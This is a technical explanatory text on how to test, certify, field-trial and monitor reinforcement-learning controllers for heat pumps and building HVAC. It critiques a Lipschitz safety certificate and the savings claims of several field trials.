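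Tuning and testing also need separate weather periods. Liebeskind and colleagues fixed ten two-week episodes in advance and used five for tuning and five for testing. Each episode began after a week of warm-up, which reduces the influence of the building's initial stored heat.

The test weather must be cold enough for the minimum-action policy to break the comfort limit. Tests are also more useful if the building, forecasts and sensors are worse than the controller was designed for. The next table shows such tests for the example room, where the lower limit is 17 °C at night and 20 °C from 07:00. The controller has learned to start full heating at 01:25, which is the right time when it is 0 °C outdoors. It makes no adjustments except to wait until a high price ends.

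| Test | Room temperature at 07:00 |
|---|---|
| Conditions as expected | 20.0 °C |
| Thermometer reads 0.5 K too high | 19.6 °C |
| Heat loss of 180 W/K instead of 150 W/K | 19.5 °C |
| Night 5 K colder than forecast | 19.3 °C |
| Price spike until 03:00, heating waits for it to end | 19.2 °C |
| Cold spell at −15 °C | 18.0 °C |

A reasonable pass rule for this room might allow an average of 2 K h a day and at most 5 K h on any one day, and require the temperature to stay within 2 K of the limit. In the cold spell, this controller would just meet the temperature requirement but exceed the one-day allowance, because the room would need another 13 hours to reach 20 °C and would accumulate 12 K h.

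If the thermometer reads 0.5 K too high, the room settles at 19.5 °C and accumulates 12 K h of discomfort a day, but the controller's log records none. A simulated test should therefore score the true temperature, and a test in a real building needs a second thermometer. The test should also include random sensor noise, since it can make a controller heat more than necessary.

Many published tests, including those of Liebeskind and colleagues, use exact forecasts. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) also used them but acknowledges that they are not available in practice. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) uses a more realistic method, in which the forecast accumulates a new random error with each step into the future. If each hour adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the forecast is typically off by 0.5 K one hour ahead and 2.4 K a day ahead. The study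 ran 100 random versions of the errors, which gives some idea of the bad cases as well as the average.

Testing a controller on altered versions of its building can reveal higher energy use as well as failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* describes tests of a trained controller on simulated versions of its building with poorer insulation, before a pilot in a real building. The controller kept the rooms comfortable but used more energy in every less insulated version.

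Price tests should include a week at triple price as well as a three-hour spike, because a long price increase can make a linear penalty too low to keep the controller within comfort limits.

Repeating the training with several random seeds tests the training method. If one training run in five produces a bad controller, five runs will still all turn out well about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five good runs are weak evidence that a sixth will be good. This matters to a designer who plans to retrain for each building. The network installed in a building has to itself pass the test, and the designer should not have picked it from a group by its score on that same test.

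The results should list discomfort by room and by hour. On the night that was 5 K colder than forecast, the room accumulated only 0.55 K h of discomfort, or 0.02 K averaged over the day, but all of it fell between 07:00 and 08:42, when the occupants were getting up.

### Measurements that expose each method's faults

When a penalty is too low, the room is cold even though the heat pump has power to spare. The test should record the heat pump's output during discomfort and for several hours before it. If the heat pump ran at full power all that time, the equipment is probably the limit. If it ran at a fraction of full power, the controller could have prevented some of the discomfort. The same days should also be run with a higher energy price or a lower heat-pump efficiency. If discomfort rises sharply as heating becomes more expensive, that suggests the penalty is too low. A poorly trained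 policy can produce the same symptoms, so the designer should also compare the policy's total reward with that of a controller that heats properly.

When the limit applies to average discomfort, testers need the daily totals, sorted from worst to best and plotted against outdoor temperature. The uneven controller produces all of its discomfort for the four weeks within 24 hours. The plot is also useful for controllers that correct themselves in operation, such as the one Shi and Jones tried in a Swiss house, because they can use allowance left over from mild days to permit more discomfort on a cold day.

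The share of heat that comes from corrections is a better measure of a policy's dependence on its filter than the number of interventions alone. If a room needs 3 kW and the policy always proposes 2.9 kW, the filter corrects every step but supplies only 3% of the heat. If the policy instead always proposes "off" and an override supplies full power when needed, the override acts in only about half of the steps but supplies all of the heat.

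### Eight zones and a worst room

Ziadi and colleagues show why room-by-room results matter. They simulated eight houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco, with a combined floor area of 256 m² and one shared outdoor heat-pump unit that can heat or cool. Every ten minutes, the controller receives 84 numbers and chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The reward includes a comfort penalty that grows linearly as temperatures move outside 20 to 26 °C.

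| Controller, one year | Steps with any zone outside the band | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 46.6% | 8,330 kWh |
| SAC | 37.8% | 6,034 kWh |
| PPO | 15.4% | 8,126 kWh |

A step counts as a violation if any of the eight zones is outside the band. This measure is strict, because eight zones that each left the band independently 2% of the time would produce a violation rate of about 15%. Kelvin-hours also account for how far and how long a zone is outside the band. PPO's median zone accumulated 615 K h over the year, or 1.7 K h a day, while SAC's accumulated 4,513 K h.

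SAC's worst zone, Zone 6, accumulated 10,713 K h outside the comfort band. At least one zone was outside the band in 37.8% of steps, so Zone 6 was outside in at most that share of steps. During those steps, it must have averaged at least 3.2 K outside the band. The zone has eight occupants in 16 m², and Ziadi and colleagues think SAC failed to anticipate how quickly they would warm it. SAC cut energy use by 27.6%, but it would leave those eight people uncomfortable.

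The rule-based controller is a weak baseline. In occupied periods it changes a setpoint only after the room is 0.5 °C outside the comfort band, so its design allows some violations. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned conventional controller or MPC would probably narrow the gap. They also trained and tested on the same typical weather year, although they added random noise to it during training.

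### How a Lipschitz certificate works

Ziadi and colleagues also present a safety certificate, a mathematical argument that the rooms will stay within the band. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which give the most that an output can change for each unit of change in an input.

Suppose a controller in the example room supplies 6 kW of heat at 20 °C and none at 21 °C, with output falling linearly in between. The designer simulates one 15-minute step from each of eleven starting temperatures, spaced 0.1 K apart from 20 to 21 °C, with the outdoor temperature at 0 °C. Every step ends inside that range, at least 0.12 K from either limit.

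Any other starting temperature between 20 and 21 °C is within 0.05 K of one of the eleven simulated ones. A difference of 1 K at the start of the step can change the result by at most 0.99 K through the room itself and 0.25 K through the controller's response, or 1.24 K in total. Every result is therefore within 0.05 × 1.24 ≈ 0.06 K of a simulated one, which is less than the 0.12 K margin. A room that starts in this range is still in it after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. Control engineers call such a range forward invariant.

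This proof applies only when the outdoor temperature is 0 °C. At −25 °C, the same controller would let a 20 °C room cool during the first step, and none of the eleven simulations would show this.

Ziadi and colleagues calculate a safety buffer for the eight zones by adding four terms. The buffer serves the same purpose as the 0.06 K above. Each term is a Lipschitz constant multiplied by a covering radius, which is meant to be the largest distance from any state to the nearest recorded one.

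| Difference from the nearest recorded state | Contribution to the buffer |
|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 0.372 °C |
| The policy's response | 0.332 °C |
| Other readings, such as weather and occupancy | 0.277 °C |
| Disturbances | 0.016 °C |
| Total | 0.997 °C |

The theorem requires the buffer to be smaller than half the band's width (3 °C) and every recorded step to end at least one buffer inside the band, between about 21 and 25 °C. The reported margin of 2.003 °C is the 3 °C half-width minus the 0.997 °C buffer.

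### How a policy with violations can seem to hold a certificate

Ziadi and colleagues certified a different policy from the one that left the band in 15.4% of steps. The original PPO policy could not meet the second condition, since some zone was outside the band in about 8,100 of the year's 52,560 steps. They therefore trained PPO again with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, and found that certification requires a reward weighted towards comfort. They report no energy use for the new policy. Their conclusion mentions the 67% cut in violations and the certified margin in the same sentence, so a reader could easily credit one controller with both.

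The margin depends only on the width of the comfort band and the size of the buffer, not on how far the rooms stayed from the comfort limits. With the same buffer, it would be 2.003 °C whether the recorded temperatures stayed near 23 °C or fell to 20.1 °C. Ziadi and colleagues support the second condition with a chart of temperatures between 20 and 26 °C, but the theorem needs them to stay between about 21 and 25 °C. A zone could therefore be comfortable at 20.5 °C and still invalidate the proof.

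A more basic problem is how Ziadi and colleagues calculate the covering radii. They take each one as the largest distance from a recorded state to its nearest recorded neighbor, which measures how closely the recorded states cluster, not how far an unrecorded state can be from all of them. Recorded temperatures of 20.0, 20.1, 25.0 and 25.1 °C would give a radius of 0.1 K, but a room at 22.5 °C is 2.4 K from the nearest of them. Covering every combination of eight temperatures between 20 and 26 °C at the reported radius of 0.0107 °C would take more than 10¹⁹ points, while a simulated year has 52,560.

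The building's Lipschitz constants are estimates as well. An optimisation method called LipSDP gives a proven upper bound for the policy network, but for the building Ziadi and colleagues used the largest change they found between pairs of similar recorded states. Larger changes may be missing from the record, which would make the estimates too low. Some may instead be too high. The constant for zone temperature is 34.6, which would allow a 1 °C difference to grow to almost 35 °C in ten minutes, whereas in the example room it would shrink slightly. Pairs of recorded states rarely differ in only one respect, so the estimates probably mix several effects.

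The certificate also doesn't cover conditions missing from the simulation, including faulty sensors, unusual weather and irregular occupancy. The simulation also used idealized performance curves for the heat pump. A designer could test the certificate's coverage by running the certified policy through new weather years and counting the states that fall outside the covering radii. For now, the certificate supports confidence, at most, in conditions very close to the simulated year.

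### What field trials measured

Field trials expose controllers to faults that simulations leave out, but they can also mislead. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers covering 206 tests. Only 16 of the papers tested reinforcement learning. All 16 trained the controller in a simulator first, and most relied on penalties to protect comfort.

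In one review, 71% of the papers were judged to have used methods that may make their savings estimates unreliable. Some compared a real controller with a simulated baseline, some controlled only part of a building, which could draw heat from the rest, and some lasted less than a week. In commercial buildings, energy savings averaged 27% when the controller ran part of the building and 13% when it ran the whole building. Among tests with none of these three problems, savings averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings.

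A short test can exaggerate savings. If the example room ends a test 1 K cooler than it began, it has lost 6 kWh of stored heat, which takes 2 kWh of electricity to replace. That is 8% of the electricity used in a one-day test but only 0.3% in a 30-day test. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least a week and preferably a month. But their checks concern energy and cost, so a test can pass all of them even if the savings come from colder rooms.

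In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for a month in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, in different winters. Both controllers changed the thermostat setpoint once an hour but never set it below 17 °C. The learned controller at first imitated the existing one to avoid erratic behavior, then updated itself from new data.

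| | Existing control | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

Accounting for the cooler house removes more than half of the learned controller's saving. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant under either adjustment.

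The occupants had chosen a schedule of 18 °C from midnight to 06:00 and 20 °C otherwise, and they could complete a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. They completed it three times under the learned controller. One report came on the second day, when the house had become quite cold. For the other two, the setpoint and room temperature were both 18 °C, which the paper describes as matching the occupants' stated preference at the time. The paper does not report how often the occupants changed the thermostat manually.

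Mulayim and colleagues partly attribute the cool house to how the controller's objective balanced comfort and energy. Yet the reward charged $3 per kelvin-hour and priced electricity at $0.15 per kWh, so each kelvin-hour counted as much as 20 kWh. Under the existing control, the house used about 0.22 kWh more for each extra kelvin-hour of cold outdoors, which makes the weight roughly 90 times a simple estimate of the threshold. The reward influenced the controller only gradually, through updates to a separate internal cost function, and most of that function's settings were still changing when the trial ended. Unfinished learning is therefore a likelier explanation than a low penalty. The thermostat also measured temperature in a different place from the controller and often stopped the heating early.

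*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a test room in California. Six heated mannequins stood in for office workers, so the test had no occupants to complain or adjust the thermostat. The learned controller chose among four combinations of outdoor-air damper and chilled-water settings. Its penalty was equivalent to 10 kWh per kelvin-hour outside 21 to 22.5 °C during the day.

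On mild days the controller saved 16.8% by drawing in cool outdoor air. On a hot day it kept the chilled water at 10 °C when the room needed 6.7 °C, and a separate safety algorithm took over after an hour. The penalty for overheating was far larger than any possible energy saving, so a weak penalty can't explain the fault. Guo and colleagues suspect that the four days selected for training included too little hot weather, and they also report unstable convergence. An acceptance test with a hot day could have revealed the fault before installation. The learned controller ran for only nine days in the trial, and two of them were hot.

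An older trial, *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning* by Liu, Balaji and colleagues, trained its controller only on a building's past data and penalized large departures from the previous policy. It measured comfort by PMV, with the usual limits of ±0.5. In real rooms on three floors, the controller used 16.7% less energy than the default rules, though the analysis covered only the first week of operation.

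*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's work with the building-equipment company Trane. Their controller ran the central cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The team found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people responsible for the buildings, and impossible to guarantee a hard limit on future measurements. Instead, the controller predicted the effects of many possible actions and discarded those likely to break a limit, allowing for uncertainty in its predictions. The building management system checked each remaining choice and could change it.

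Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the old one, and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Daily alternation evens out differences in weather but could mislead in a heavy heated building. If the learned controller let the example room cool by 1 K each day and the old one had to warm it up again, the learned controller would use about 22 kWh of electricity and the old one about 26 kWh. The learned controller would appear to save 15%, almost all of it by shifting heating to the old controller's days.

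### Monitoring and handing back control

A cautious installation begins in shadow mode, in which the learned controller records the commands it would give while the old controller runs the building. Ali and colleagues are running their hotel controller in shadow mode on 104 cooling units. Shadow mode can reveal missing data, implausible commands and large disagreements with the old controller. It can't show whether the learned controller would keep rooms comfortable, because its commands never affect the rooms. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and plan an active pilot before they claim any savings.

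Their system can move a unit from shadow mode to active control after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it returns the unit to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. Both thresholds are lenient. If the learned controller switched off the heating in the example room, a 60% rule applied to the past 24 hours would act after 14.4 hours, when the room had fallen to 14 °C. A rule based on 3 K h of discomfort in the past 24 hours would act after 3.5 hours, at 18.3 °C. It would also keep the steady controller from the start of this section in active control.

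Comfort is only one of the records worth keeping. Others can give earlier warning:

- **Occupant overrides:** how often people change the thermostat, in which direction and at what hour, compared with the same count under the old controller. A low count is weak evidence of comfort, because people may put on a sweater or plug in a heater.
- **Filter interventions:** the share of heat that corrections supply, and every case in which the filter finds no solution.
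- **Commands carried out:** whether the equipment actually adopted each setting. The Indiana trial lost about seven days to five failures of communication or measurement. Mulayim and colleagues advise reading the setpoint back before a controller learns from the result, since it may otherwise learn from an action that never took place.

A controller that keeps learning can change after passing its acceptance test. The hotel system trains a new version each night, scores it on data from Sundays held out from training, and keeps the old version so that operators can restore it. A building occupied in winter would also need the cold-weather tests repeated before each new version is installed.

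The learned controller should hand control to the backup controller when total discomfort exceeds a set limit, as well as for the usual reasons, such as a missing sensor reading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned controller in the DeepMind and Trane system returned control to the building's existing rules when it could find no safe action. The designer should trigger each of these handovers on purpose before the first cold spell to check that the backup controller takes over.

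If the room is cold while the heat pump is already at full power, the thermostat can't do any better than the learned controller, and the system should alert a technician. In other cases the thermostat should stay in control until someone has found the cause, because a learned controller that resumes automatically the next morning may switch the heating off again the next night.
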